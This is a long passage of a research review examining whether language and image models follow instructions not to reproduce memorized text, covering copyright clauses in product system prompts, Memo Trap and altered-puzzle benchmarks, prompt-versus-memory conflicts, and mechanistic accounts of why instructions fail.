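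To create a model with known memorized text, Wei and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on CNN articles. They gave it the start of each of 1,000 articles and compared its continuation with the original, using eight measures of similarity. They tested six instructions this way, along with several other methods of preventing copying. Their main score is a win rate, the chance that a method's output resembles the original less than a randomly chosen other method's output does. Bing Chat's clause did best of the six instructions, raising the win rate from 19.6 to 54.1 percent. Of the other methods, only three forms of unlearning scored higher.

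The 54 percent win rate measures how the clause compared with the alternatives the team chose, not the share of copies it prevented, and it would change with different alternatives. The copying that remained is visible only in the spread of individual results, where some outputs still matched long stretches of the original articles.

The examples in Wei and colleagues' paper suggest that the clause worked by triggering refusals. In one case, the model without the clause reproduced 123 consecutive words from a report on the death of the baseball pitcher Nick Adenhart. With the clause, it refused, explaining that continuing would mean providing news article content. In another case, the original Llama 2 model had the full article in its prompt and reproduced the same 154 words with or without the clause. The team suggests that a model that does not refuse within the first few tokens will probably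 copy as though the instruction were absent.

In their other tests, which all put the article in the prompt, the effect varied by model. Bing Chat's clause more than doubled the win rate of Llama 2 7B Chat on news articles, from 25.4 to 59.1 percent. It made little difference for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 18.7 percent against 16.4. Google had not trained Gemma to use system prompts, so the team put the clause in front of the user's request. Bing Chat's clause did not help on DBRX, but DBRX's own clause raised the win rate from 28.2 to 38.3 percent. These results suggest that a clause works better on a model whose training prepared it for such clauses, although they come from tests of copying from a prompt, which is not memorization.

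The product clauses also differ in what the model has to detect. Copilot's clause applies when a user requests a certain kind of text, which a model can usually identify from the request. Bing Chat's clause covers the reply, so in principle the model has to detect that its own output matches a protected work. Chen and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning does not train models to do this. A clause about requests also doesn't apply to most of the copies that Aerni and colleagues found, since a person who wants a tutorial on web servers is not asking for a copyrighted work. Copilot's clause also exempts code, which made up much of the longest copied text in that study.

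### Refusing and rewording

An instruction can reduce copying by making the model refuse or by making it write something new. A refusal prevents all copying but gives the user nothing, which may be right if they wanted the protected text but is a failure if they wanted a blog post. Aerni and colleagues left refusals out, De Wynter and colleagues' scoring could reward them, and Wei and colleagues' similarity measures give them excellent scores. An instruction that only made a model refuse more often would therefore look useless in the first test and very effective in the other two.

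Wei and colleagues found that Bing Chat's clause also made the model less accurate on factual questions about news articles. Its score for matching the correct answer fell from about 40 to 33 out of 100 when the clause was present. The score fell just as much for articles outside the set that the team wanted to protect. The clause named no particular articles, so the model had no way to treat the two groups differently. The extra training on CNN articles had already lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from the original Llama 2's 48 to 35. A model that hadn't been weakened this way might have followed the clause with a smaller drop in performance, and DBRX's performance barely fell when it had its own clause.

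Mueller and colleagues offer a better way to tell whether a model avoids copying copyrighted text in particular or avoids quoting in general. They prompted instruction-tuned models for text from 20 copyrighted and 20 public-domain books, and compared how much the models reproduced from each group. A model that freely reproduces Dickens but not a living novelist's work is distinguishing between them, while one that reproduces neither may be refusing everything or may not have memorized the books. The researchers also sorted the answers that didn't copy into types such as refusals, summaries and invented passages. They studied only default behaviour, but the same comparison with and without an instruction not to copy would show whether the instruction makes a model more selective or just makes it quote less.

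*CopyShield* (Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) includes both prompts designed to draw out a book's text and short factual questions that the model should still answer. One defence, a form of further training, would have ranked first if only copied words were counted. It cut literal copying by Llama 3.1 8B almost to zero, but it also turned 58 percent of the model's answers to the factual questions into repetitive loops.

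### How well the results apply to newer models

The newest models in the four tests came out in 2024, and developers have released several generations since. Two benchmarks from 2026 do not show whether telling newer models not to copy works. Alshehyari and colleagues compare three other kinds of defence on models from 2024, and Barmina and colleagues study base models without giving them any such instruction.

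Newer chatbots generally follow instructions better than Llama 2 or early ChatGPT did, so telling them not to copy should produce more rewording and more appropriate refusals. They may also have memorized more, which would leave more copying to suppress. The average drop in copying may well be larger now than the three to ten points that Aerni and colleagues measured. It is harder to guess whether newer chatbots still produce the longest copies, because a model has to recognize that it is reciting to prevent them, and a request for a tutorial, unlike one for a protected text, contains no sign that the model might recite.

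## Do models recite familiar text when asked for something else?

Models do recite familiar text when a user asks for a variation on it, and some models from 2026 still do so often. The rate varies widely with the task and the model. In tests of this behaviour, the user asks for a proverb with a new ending or poses a famous riddle with one detail changed, without telling the model not to copy. The model fails when it responds as if it had received the original. These failures are easier to score than failures to be original, because the request determines what a right answer looks like.

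### Quotes with the wrong ending

The best-known test is Memo Trap, which Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu entered in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. One of its 936 prompts asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and then gives the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to "heavy" and to the usual ending, "fonder", without having it write anything, and marks it right if "heavy" is more likely. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

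A companion task, Resisting Correction, asks a model to repeat word for word a sentence that contains something odd, such as a typing error or a famous quote with one word changed. In one example the sentence includes the misspelling "prios", and a model fails if it gives "priors" a higher probability. People who checked samples of both tasks agreed with the intended answers every time.

The contest's organizers, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, ran the tasks on model families from several companies (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023). Accuracy on Memo Trap fell as models got larger in nearly every family, and GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. Surprisingly, the decline on Resisting Correction was steeper in two families further trained to follow instructions or please users. However, the team gave one of those families plain text instead of the dialogue format it had trained on,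 which may have lowered its scores.

McKenzie and colleagues attribute these failures to strong expectations that models learn from their training text. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023 or earlier and could not reason before choosing an ending.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

The downward trend did not hold for all the tasks. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. On six of the eleven prize-winning tasks, including Memo Trap and Resisting Correction, accuracy fell with size and then rose at the largest size. On four others, accuracy still fell as the models grew.

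The "U-shaped" recovery was small. On Memo Trap, the largest PaLM model scored only slightly higher than the next largest and was still below chance. On Resisting Correction, it still did no better than the smallest. Prompting helped more than scale. When the Google team showed the models one worked example with its reasoning written out and let them reason before answering, Memo Trap scores rose for every PaLM model with at least 8 billion parameters.

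Later models learned to reason at length without a worked example. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave nine of the prize tasks to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and varied how much each model reasoned. All three did better on Resisting Correction with more reasoning. On Memo Trap, o3 and o4-mini also improved, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped when extended reasoning was turned on, then stayed level however long it reasoned. If more reasoning drew the model back to the proverb, accuracy should have kept falling, so the drop may come from something about turning extended reasoning on.

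The same team found a clearer case of reasoning leading a model to familiar text. They wrote trivial counting questions in the style of famous paradoxes. One describes the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one. The models often began their reasoning by naming the paradox, then applied its complicated solution. Claude Opus 4 and the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 became less accurate as they reasoned longer. Adding irrelevant mathematical puzzles to the question made o3 more accurate, probably because they made the paradox harder to recognize.

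### Puzzles with one detail changed

Altered puzzles test something similar with longer texts. One well-known puzzle starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can all the chameleons end up the same colour? The answer is no, and the proof takes some thought. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) changes the 13 to 15. The answer is then yes, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

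The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, made 97 famous puzzles trivial in this way. All ten models they tested did worse on the easy versions than on the originals. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with 30 riddles and newer models. In one original riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick.

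| Test | Who answered | Original puzzles correct | Altered puzzles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malek and colleagues | GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Malek and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| Malek and colleagues | o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |
| Fascendini and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |
| Fascendini and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| Fascendini and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |
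| Fascendini and colleagues | 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

A model might get an altered puzzle wrong because it is bad at the easy problem, not because it is reciting from memory. To check this, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles with the same logic in a different setting, so that the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. All nine models in this comparison did better on the rewritten versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 55 to 66 percent and o3 from 75 to 80 percent, though the o3 gain amounts to only about three puzzles. The researchers also read the solutions by hand and found that on 22 of the 97 trivial puzzles, OpenAI's o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to that of the original puzzle.

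Fascendini and colleagues measured memorization directly by giving each model the first 40 percent of each original riddle and asking for the rest word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 13 of the 30 riddles almost exactly. The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall lowered the odds of solving the altered riddle by 24 percent.

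That effect is modest, and it varied widely between the two models that recalled the most riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 30 percent of the altered riddles, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 91 percent. A model can therefore remember the original riddle and still solve the altered one. Differences in training or in how the models generate answers must matter a great deal, but the experiment can't separate the two.

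The riddle scores also probably overstate how badly current models do. No model used extended reasoning, and each had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation. Some of the altered questions are also odd. For example, asking how a cowboy could arrive on Friday and leave on Monday suggests that there is something to explain. People got about a fifth of the altered riddles wrong too, but they still did far better than most of the models on the same wording.

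*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The leading models solved nearly all the originals but many fewer of the altered versions, where they often gave the stock solution instead. Prompts that made the models think in a more structured way raised the scores but did not close the gap.

### False statements in the prompt

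Researchers have also tested prompts that contradict a fact the model has memorized. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks what the capital of Poland is. There is no single right answer, because a user who is making up a story wants "London", while a user who has pasted in an unreliable web page may want "Warsaw". The test shows whether the model answers from the prompt or from memory.

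*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on such questions. Larger models tended to give the memorized answer more often, as in the early Memo Trap results. Part of the trend arises because small models haven't memorized some of the facts and so can't recite them. But the trend also appeared for national capitals, which most of the models have memorized well.

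Further training had no consistent effect. On the capitals, instruction tuning raised the share of memorized answers by 41 percentage points in Mistral's Ministral 3 models, while Alibaba's post-training lowered it by 10 points in the Qwen3 models. The wording of the prompt mattered more. For one Qwen3 model, replacing a plain question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course" changed the share of memorized answers by 95 points. A result from a single prompt template may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves in general.

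Recent commercial models mostly follow the prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 facts, mainly about films, books and other creative works. The table shows how often each model repeated a false statement from the prompt. In the second condition, the model answered the question before seeing the statement. The third condition used 100 of the facts, and the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge.

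| Model | Statement alone | After its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

When the prompt instead told the models to use only the document, all five repeated the false statement every time. For the three commercial models, one sentence about which source to trust changed the result by about 90 points. This is the strongest evidence in any of these tests that an instruction can override a memorized answer.

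The first column is weaker evidence than it appears, because the models often had no correct answer to override. Without any document, GPT-5.5 answered 62 percent of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 52 percent. But even when the prompt reminded them of a correct answer they had given, GPT-5.5 switched to the false statement 98 percent of the time and Claude 93 percent. Well-known facts were harder to displace when a model had given its answer in an earlier turn. Claude then accepted false statements for 95 percent of the most obscure subjects and 72 percent of the most popular ones.

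The results are similar when models write from supplied data. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine open-weight models turn small tables of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. False data lowered the average faithfulness score by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. Telling the models to treat the data as authoritative made no useful difference, since there was little to fix.

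Models still failed occasionally. Llama 4 Scout was told to preserve all values exactly, but when given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, it wrote the true date, 1620. The low average may also be partly due to the choice of obscure local facts. The best model could tell true, false and invented data apart only 54 percent of the time, so many of the false statements probably did not conflict with anything it had stored.

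Together, the puzzle and fact tests suggest that models handle a change better when the prompt states the new answer. For example, "The capital of Poland is London" contains the word the model needs. When a puzzle has 15 chameleons instead of 13, the prompt doesn't give the new answer, so the model has to notice the change and work out what follows from it.

### From one word to a long passage

Memo Trap also tells the model which word to use, so it is a poor stand-in for an instruction not to copy. Unlike a request for "heavy", a request for an original tutorial doesn't specify what should replace the memorized text or where.

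Extended reasoning probably helps less with the tutorial than with Memo Trap. Before answering a Memo Trap prompt, a reasoning model can generate the usual proverb, compare its last word with the requested word, and replace it. Checking a draft of several hundred words for memorized passages is harder, because the request doesn't identify them. None of these experiments tested whether models can do this, so the gains of o3 and o4-mini on Memo Trap are weak evidence about whether reasoning prevents copying of long passages.

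Progress on Resisting Correction is even weaker evidence about suppression, since a model succeeds at that task by copying its prompt exactly. The gains show that models have become better at reproducing unusual text when a user wants it, which is useful but almost the opposite of avoiding a copy.

Proverbs are in one respect harder to avoid reciting than novels. Millions of people have written "absence makes the heart grow fonder", so "fonder" is close to certain after "absence makes the heart grow". The next word in a memorized novel is often less certain, and a model can stop copying at any of hundreds of points. A model that recites a proverb when asked for something else might still be able to avoid reciting a chapter.

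Memo Trap is also too small to rule out rare failures. A model that got all 936 prompts right could still fail on up to 0.3 percent of similar prompts. That is about thirty times the rate at which Aerni and colleagues found 1,000-character copies in everyday answers.

A closer test would be to ask a model to retell a memorized page with specified details changed, then measure how much of the text between the changes is copied. A model could get every changed detail right, as Memo Trap requires, and still reproduce the rest of the page word for word.

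## Why does an instruction lose to a memorized sequence?

Tests of instructions not to copy have counted copies in the output, so they show how often an instruction fails but not why. There are four plausible reasons. The memorized text may influence the output more than the instruction does. Forbidding something by name may make the model more likely to produce it. The model may not detect that it is copying. Its training may never have included requests not to copy. More than one of these could be true, and most of the evidence comes from tasks much shorter than reciting a page.

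### When memorized text outweighs the instruction

The simplest assumption is that an instruction lowers the logit of every memorized token by about the same amount. Suppose a model chooses between the memorized token and one alternative at each of 50 steps, and telling it not to copy reduces the memorized token's logit lead by 3.

| Lead without the instruction | Chance of copying all 50 tokens | Lead with the instruction | Chance of copying all 50 tokens |
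|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 99.9% | 8 | 98% |
| 8 | 98% | 5 | 71% |
| 5 | 71% | 2 | 0.2% |

The same instruction prevents about a quarter of the copies when the lead is 8 and almost all of them when it is 5. If 95 of 100 passages had a lead of 5 and the other five had a lead of 8, one attempt at each would produce about 73 copies without the instruction and about four with it, nearly all from the five passages with the larger lead. The number of copies would fall by 95 percent, but the model would still recite the most firmly memorized passages most of the time.

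Copy length follows a similar pattern. In this two-way choice, a copy with a lead of *g* averages *e*^*g* tokens before the first miss, so reducing the lead by 3 makes copies about 20 times shorter. A typical run of 150 tokens shrinks to seven, too few for most readers to notice, but a run of 3,000 shrinks to 150, which is still a long paragraph. Similarly, Aerni and colleagues found that the average fell sharply, while the longest matches got shorter but did not disappear.

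Leads this large occur. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) reports that models reproducing memorized text tend to have a wider gap between their top two logits than models improvising. Cooper and colleagues found some 50-token passages with a probability above 90 percent, which corresponds to a lead of about 6 in the two-way illustration. Reducing that lead by 3 would still leave a one-in-eight chance of reproducing the whole passage.

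There is less evidence that the reduction is constant. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's internal state, shifted the log-odds of a behaviour by a constant amount at a given steering strength. In a two-way choice, the log-odds are the same as the logit lead. An instruction works differently, so this finding is only an analogy.

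Tests with factual questions also suggest that stronger memories are harder to override. In Jeripity Venkata's test of conflicting facts, the odds that a model would abandon its own answer fell by 31 to 40 percent with each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the subject's popularity.

Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024) formalize this explanation in *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*. They treat a model's prediction as the product of two other predictions, each raised to a power that sets its weight. One uses the whole prompt, and the other just continues the nearby text. They say a text creates a "strong prior" if removing the task description hardly changes what the model predicts next.

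In one of their examples, they gave text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, the letters P to T with a note telling it to skip U. The model still gave U a probability of 0.98, compared with 0.99 without the note. When they kept the note but removed the letters P to S, the probability fell to 0.54. The instruction had less effect when the model saw more of the familiar sequence. If memorized prose works the same way, copying gets harder to stop as it continues, because each copied sentence becomes part of the text the model is continuing from.

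Their remedy, prior-aware decoding, runs the model twice at each step, once with the full prompt and once without the task description. It then exaggerates the difference between the two sets of logits:

new logits = full-prompt logits + α × (full-prompt logits − shortened-prompt logits)

In the illustration, the memorized token led by 8 without the instruction and by 5 with it. Setting α to 2 triples the instruction's effect and changes the lead to 5 + 2 × (5 − 8) = −1, so the alternative is now more likely.

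Douglas and colleagues tried this on eleven models and four kinds of task, three of them from the contest that produced Memo Trap. With α at 2, performance improved in 41 of the 44 combinations of model and task. One task asked for a sequence that alternated between A and B but ended in anything except B. On that task, Llama 2 13B's chance of a correct ending rose from 4 to 47 percent.

In most cases, the instructions must have moved the logits in the right direction but not far enough, because if the models had ignored them completely, there would have been no difference to exaggerate. This is good evidence that familiar patterns can outweigh instructions, though all the models date from 2023 or earlier and none of the tasks involved a long memorized passage.

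In a more recent study, *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and asked for a short joke that did not reveal it. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same stock joke about atoms for 11 of 15 secret words. The joke followed the instruction, but its repetition shows that a model can produce a familiar text with almost no influence from the rest of the prompt.

### When naming a word makes it likelier

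Prior-aware decoding would make the forbidden text even more likely if the instruction itself raised that text's probability. Trying not to think of a white bear can make people think of it more often, an effect psychologists call ironic rebound. Something similar could happen in a language model, because an instruction that forbids a word also puts that word in the prompt.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this with 2,500 prompts that have an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is". The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was told not to use the obvious word and answered each prompt 16 times. Rana defines "semantic pressure" as the probability that the model gives the forbidden word when nothing forbids it. The model broke the rule in 5 percent of its answers when the pressure was below 0.2 and in 44 percent when it was 0.8 or more. Pressure predicts the average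 failure rate well, but individual prompts vary widely around it.

Rana then took the model's top-ranked answer to each prompt and checked how the instruction changed the forbidden word's probability. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which Rana reran every experiment and added the comparison with successes.

| Effect of the instruction on the forbidden word | When the model used the word anyway | When the model avoided it |
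|---|---|---|
| Lowered its probability by more than 10 points | 39.9% | 54.1% |
| Lowered it by 10 points or less, or not at all | 32.9% | 33.1% |
| Raised its probability | 27.2% | 12.8% |

Naming the forbidden word sometimes makes the model more likely to use it, but in most failures the instruction was simply too weak. This effect was most typical of words the model was otherwise unlikely to use. In failures on prompts with a pressure below 0.2, the instruction raised the forbidden word's probability by an average of 41 points, but there were only 62 such failures. Memorized passages are the opposite case, because the model already assigns each next token a very high probability.

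At high pressure, the instruction reduced the word's probability by an average of 90 percentage points when it worked and 19 when it failed. Part of that gap exists by definition, because a prompt counts as a failure only if the forbidden word stays likely. Converting the average probabilities at the model's final layer into logits gives a reduction of roughly 4 in the successes and 1 in the failures. The illustration's constant reduction of 3 is therefore a reasonable size, but the actual reduction varies between prompts.

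Rana also looked at where in the model the instruction takes effect. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes the result. In the last six of Qwen's 28 layers, the feed-forward networks raised the forbidden word's logit, and near the end attention lowered it. In the final layer, the feed-forward network added 12.4 logits and attention subtracted 0.8 in the high-pressure failures, compared with 9.7 added and 1.2 subtracted in the successes. Without the instruction, the two groups looked almost the same.

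To test whether these layers cause the difference, Rana replaced the model's internal state at a late layer with the state from a run without the instruction. When the model had obeyed, this raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 38 points, so the suppression does happen in the late layers. The same replacement in early layers had no effect. When the model had disobeyed, the replacement lowered the probability by up to 15 points, which fits the idea that naming the word had made it more likely in some of those cases. These experiments tested single words and do not show where a model stores a memorized passage, which matters more for unlearning.

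Greater attention to the forbidden word than to "do not" cannot explain why the model disobeyed, because it occurred in 90 percent of the failures and 93 percent of the successes.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) told nine open models not to mention a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the word's probability. In most models, the word was more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest filler text. The researchers call this ironic rebound.

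But that comparison does not show that the instruction backfired. Any word is likely to recur soon after it appears, and the baseline was the same instruction followed by more text, not a prompt without the instruction. Several of the models, such as GPT-2 Small and Pythia, were base models that had not been trained to follow instructions. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the most recent, showed little or no rebound.

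Mann and colleagues disabled the attention heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct, the separate units that make up attention, one at a time. About 30 percent of the heads had been suppressing the forbidden word, 27 percent had been making it more likely, and the rest had little effect. The early layers mostly suppressed the word, and the heads that promoted it most were in the middle layers. These locations differ from the late layers Rana identified, perhaps because the models and methods differ, but both studies found that some parts of the model suppress the word while others promote it.

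A forbidden concept can also stay active inside a model that obeys the instruction. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to detect a concept from a model's internal state. When Llama 3.1 8B avoided a forbidden concept, the classifiers still detected it much more strongly than when the prompt never mentioned it. The signal was usually weaker than when the prompt asked for the concept, whereas a full rebound would have made it stronger.

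*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Anthropic's Claude models. Most of them represented a word they were told not to think about, but in newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, the representation faded before the final layer, where it could have affected the output.

Naming forbidden words also works well on average. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play Taboo, a party game in which players describe a word without using a list of related words. Gemma 3 4B's descriptions obeyed the rules 34 percent of the time without the list in the prompt and 91 percent of the time with it. Steering the model's internal state away from the forbidden words without naming them reached only 56 percent.

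### From one forbidden word to a page

Unlike a ban on a word, an instruction not to copy usually doesn't specify which tokens to avoid. The copyright clauses from Copilot, DBRX and Bing Chat mention books, lyrics and news articles but not the words inside them. Mentioning the forbidden words can therefore explain little of the copying that remains under such clauses. Naming may matter more when an instruction identifies a particular novel, since the title could make the model more likely to produce its text.

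Rana's violation rates do not apply to passages either. If each token of a memorized passage independently had a 44 percent chance of appearing despite an instruction, a model would have almost no chance of copying 50 tokens in a row. Yet the models in Aerni and colleagues' study sometimes copied more than 600 characters when instructed to be original. Either a general instruction affects each token much less than a ban on a named word does, or it tends to succeed or fail for a whole passage at once.

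The second possibility fits Wei and colleagues' suggestion that a copyright clause works only if the model refuses within the first few tokens. A refusal changes everything that follows. Once the model starts to recite, it has more and more of the memorized text in its context.

Reasoning is also likely to help less with memorized passages than with forbidden words. In the Taboo study, reasoning raised GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from 72 to 97 percent. A reasoning model can check a draft against a short list of forbidden words, but an instruction not to copy doesn't provide such a list.

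Success also means something different for a banned word than for a memorized passage. Replacing "Paris" with "the French capital" is enough to follow a ban on the word, but a model that changes one word on a memorized page has still copied the page. Even if it changes every word, it may keep the characters and events.

Holtzman and West's experiment shows how that could happen. They also asked the models for stories of about 450 words, and none of the stories contained the secret word. But when a model read two stories and had to pick the one written with a particular secret, it chose correctly up to 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For the secret "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about an elegant stringed instrument and its bow.

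When the instruction also told the models to avoid related themes, most of them overcorrected, and the accuracy of the guesses fell well below 50 percent. The secret still shaped the story, but in the opposite direction. The secret came from the prompt, not from memory, so the result is only suggestive about memorized content. It fits with the non-literal copying that Chen and colleagues found in models asked for original stories.

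### Whether a model can tell that it is copying

To follow a general instruction not to copy, a model has to distinguish reciting from composing. Chen and colleagues suspect that models never learn to do this, but they did not test the idea, and evidence from other studies is mixed.

Information about whether a token is memorized does seem to exist inside the model. *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found a single internal value, in the tenth layer of the model it studied, that separated memorized tokens from others with 99 percent accuracy. The wider gap between the top two logits is a less specific clue, because models are also confident about stock phrases and routine code, which nobody would call copied.

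Models can use some of this information when asked directly. *DE-COP* (2024) presents a passage from a book alongside three paraphrases and asks the model to pick the original. Claude 2.1's answers separated books it had trained on from newer ones with a score of 0.88 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People did better on the newer books, so the model's advantage with older ones probably came from memory.

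However, those scores combine many passages from each book. When *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) applied the method to single passages, the scores were only about 0.58 to 0.63. Following an instruction not to copy is harder still, because the model has to recognize a passage while writing it, without being asked to identify it and without paraphrases to compare it with.

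Claude models have a related ability. In the Anthropic experiments, researchers inserted a random word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually replied that the word was an accident, and the researchers found signs that the models were checking against their earlier internal states. But a recited sentence would pass that check because the model did produce it as intended, so the check doesn't show where the wording came from.

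Even if a model has a reliable internal signal of copying, that signal may not affect its output. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes a method that connects the two from outside the model. The method uses one direction in the model's internal state to detect verbatim reproduction, a separate direction to steer away from it, and a threshold to determine when to steer. If detection and control need different directions, the signal could be present without changing what the model writes.

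### What instruction tuning covers

Instruction tuning may never have taught models how to handle a request not to copy. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) points out that research on instruction tuning has mainly tested whether models can do new tasks, not whether they can override a familiar one when told to. Summarizing an article or writing a poem is a new task in this sense, while "Write this, but not the way you have seen it written" requires the model to override a familiar one.

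Some instruction tuning may even strengthen a model's reliance on memory. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) gave short, unsupported false statements to base and instruction-tuned models from three families. In the Llama family, the base model followed the statement 67.5 percent of the time and the tuned model 26.3 percent. The other two families changed in the same direction. Relying on memory is sensible when a prompt contains a falsehood, but it would not help a model that is supposed to avoid memorized text. This effect of tuning is not a general rule, since Fouilhé and colleagues found that tuning pushed different model families in opposite directions.

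Some indirect evidence suggests that the training data matter. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 70B copied in 0.1 percent of cases, about a tenth as often as Tulu 2, which started from the same base model. Meta has not published its training data, so nobody outside the company can say what caused the difference, and these figures describe default behaviour, not the response to an instruction. DBRX also responded better to its own copyright clause than to Bing Chat's, which fits if Databricks trained the model with such clauses.

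A direct test would be to train a model on the kind of request missing from its training. *ParaPO* (2025) comes close, using training examples in which a system prompt turns copying on or off. If a model can learn to follow those prompts, a lack of suitable training was at least part of the problem.

### Telling the explanations apart

The most likely account combines two of the four explanations. Memorized text outweighs the instruction, which has little weight partly because the model does not reliably recognize what it is copying. Better training could improve both that recognition and the instruction's weight. Naming the unwanted text in the instruction does have an effect, but probably a small one for long passages.

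Researchers could test much of this by running a model through the true text of passages with known memorization strength, with and without an instruction not to copy, and recording how each correct token's lead changes. They would do the same with unseen passages by the same authors.

- If memorized text simply outweighs the instruction, the leads should fall by similar amounts in weakly and strongly memorized passages, and copying should survive where the leads were largest. Prior-aware decoding should then prevent many of the remaining copies.
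- If naming is the problem, the leads should rise when the instruction names the book and fall when it does not.
- If the model fails to recognize copying, a general instruction should lower the leads no more for memorized passages than for unseen ones. Identifying the book and chapter should help, the reverse of what the naming explanation predicts. The researchers should not quote the passage itself, because a model can copy from its prompt.

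To test the role of training, the researchers would also need to train the model to obey instructions not to copy one set of books, then test it on others. If it improved, it could have learned to recognize copying or to act on something it already recognized. Asking it to pick out memorized passages before and after the training would help show which.

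## Do image models obey instructions not to reproduce what they memorized?

Image models often draw what a prompt tells them to leave out. Developers get better results by rewriting the prompt or by using a separate control called a negative prompt, but both work best when somebody knows in advance what to exclude. Tests of these methods cover everyday objects and famous characters. None measures whether an instruction can stop a model from reproducing a particular training photograph, the kind of copying that first drew attention to the problem.

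### From noise to a picture

Most image generators are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in the image and removes some of it. It repeats this, usually for 4 to 50 steps. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, and layers called cross-attention let each region of the picture use information from each word.

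A technique called guidance makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. At every step the model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = empty + *s* × (prompt − empty)

The guidance scale *s* is often about 7.5. A negative prompt is a description of what the user does not want, and it takes the place of the empty prompt. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, give the standard rule:

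guided prediction = negative + *s* × (prompt − negative)

When *s* is 7.5, this equals 7.5 times the prompt's prediction minus 6.5 times the negative prompt's. A user who wants a portrait without glasses types "glasses" as the negative prompt, rather than "no glasses", because the subtraction already supplies the negation.

### Copies of training photographs

The original evidence of copying comes from two studies of Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open model from 2022. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), a team led by Nicholas Carlini took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in the model's training data and generated 500 pictures from each, or 175 million in all. Different starting noise normally gives different pictures, so if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the team suspected memorization and compared them with the training images. A pixel-by-pixel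 comparison confirmed 94 copies, and checking the most likely matches by eye raised the total to 109. Most of the copied images appeared at least 100 times in the training data.

Google's Imagen, a larger model that Google had not released, reproduced 23 images from its 1,000 most-duplicated prompts. This isn't directly comparable with Stable Diffusion's 109 from 350,000, because the smaller sample contains only the most extreme cases of duplication. In a separate test on unusual images, Imagen reproduced three of 500, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. Each of those three images occurred only once in Imagen's training data. Imagen therefore seems to have memorized more.

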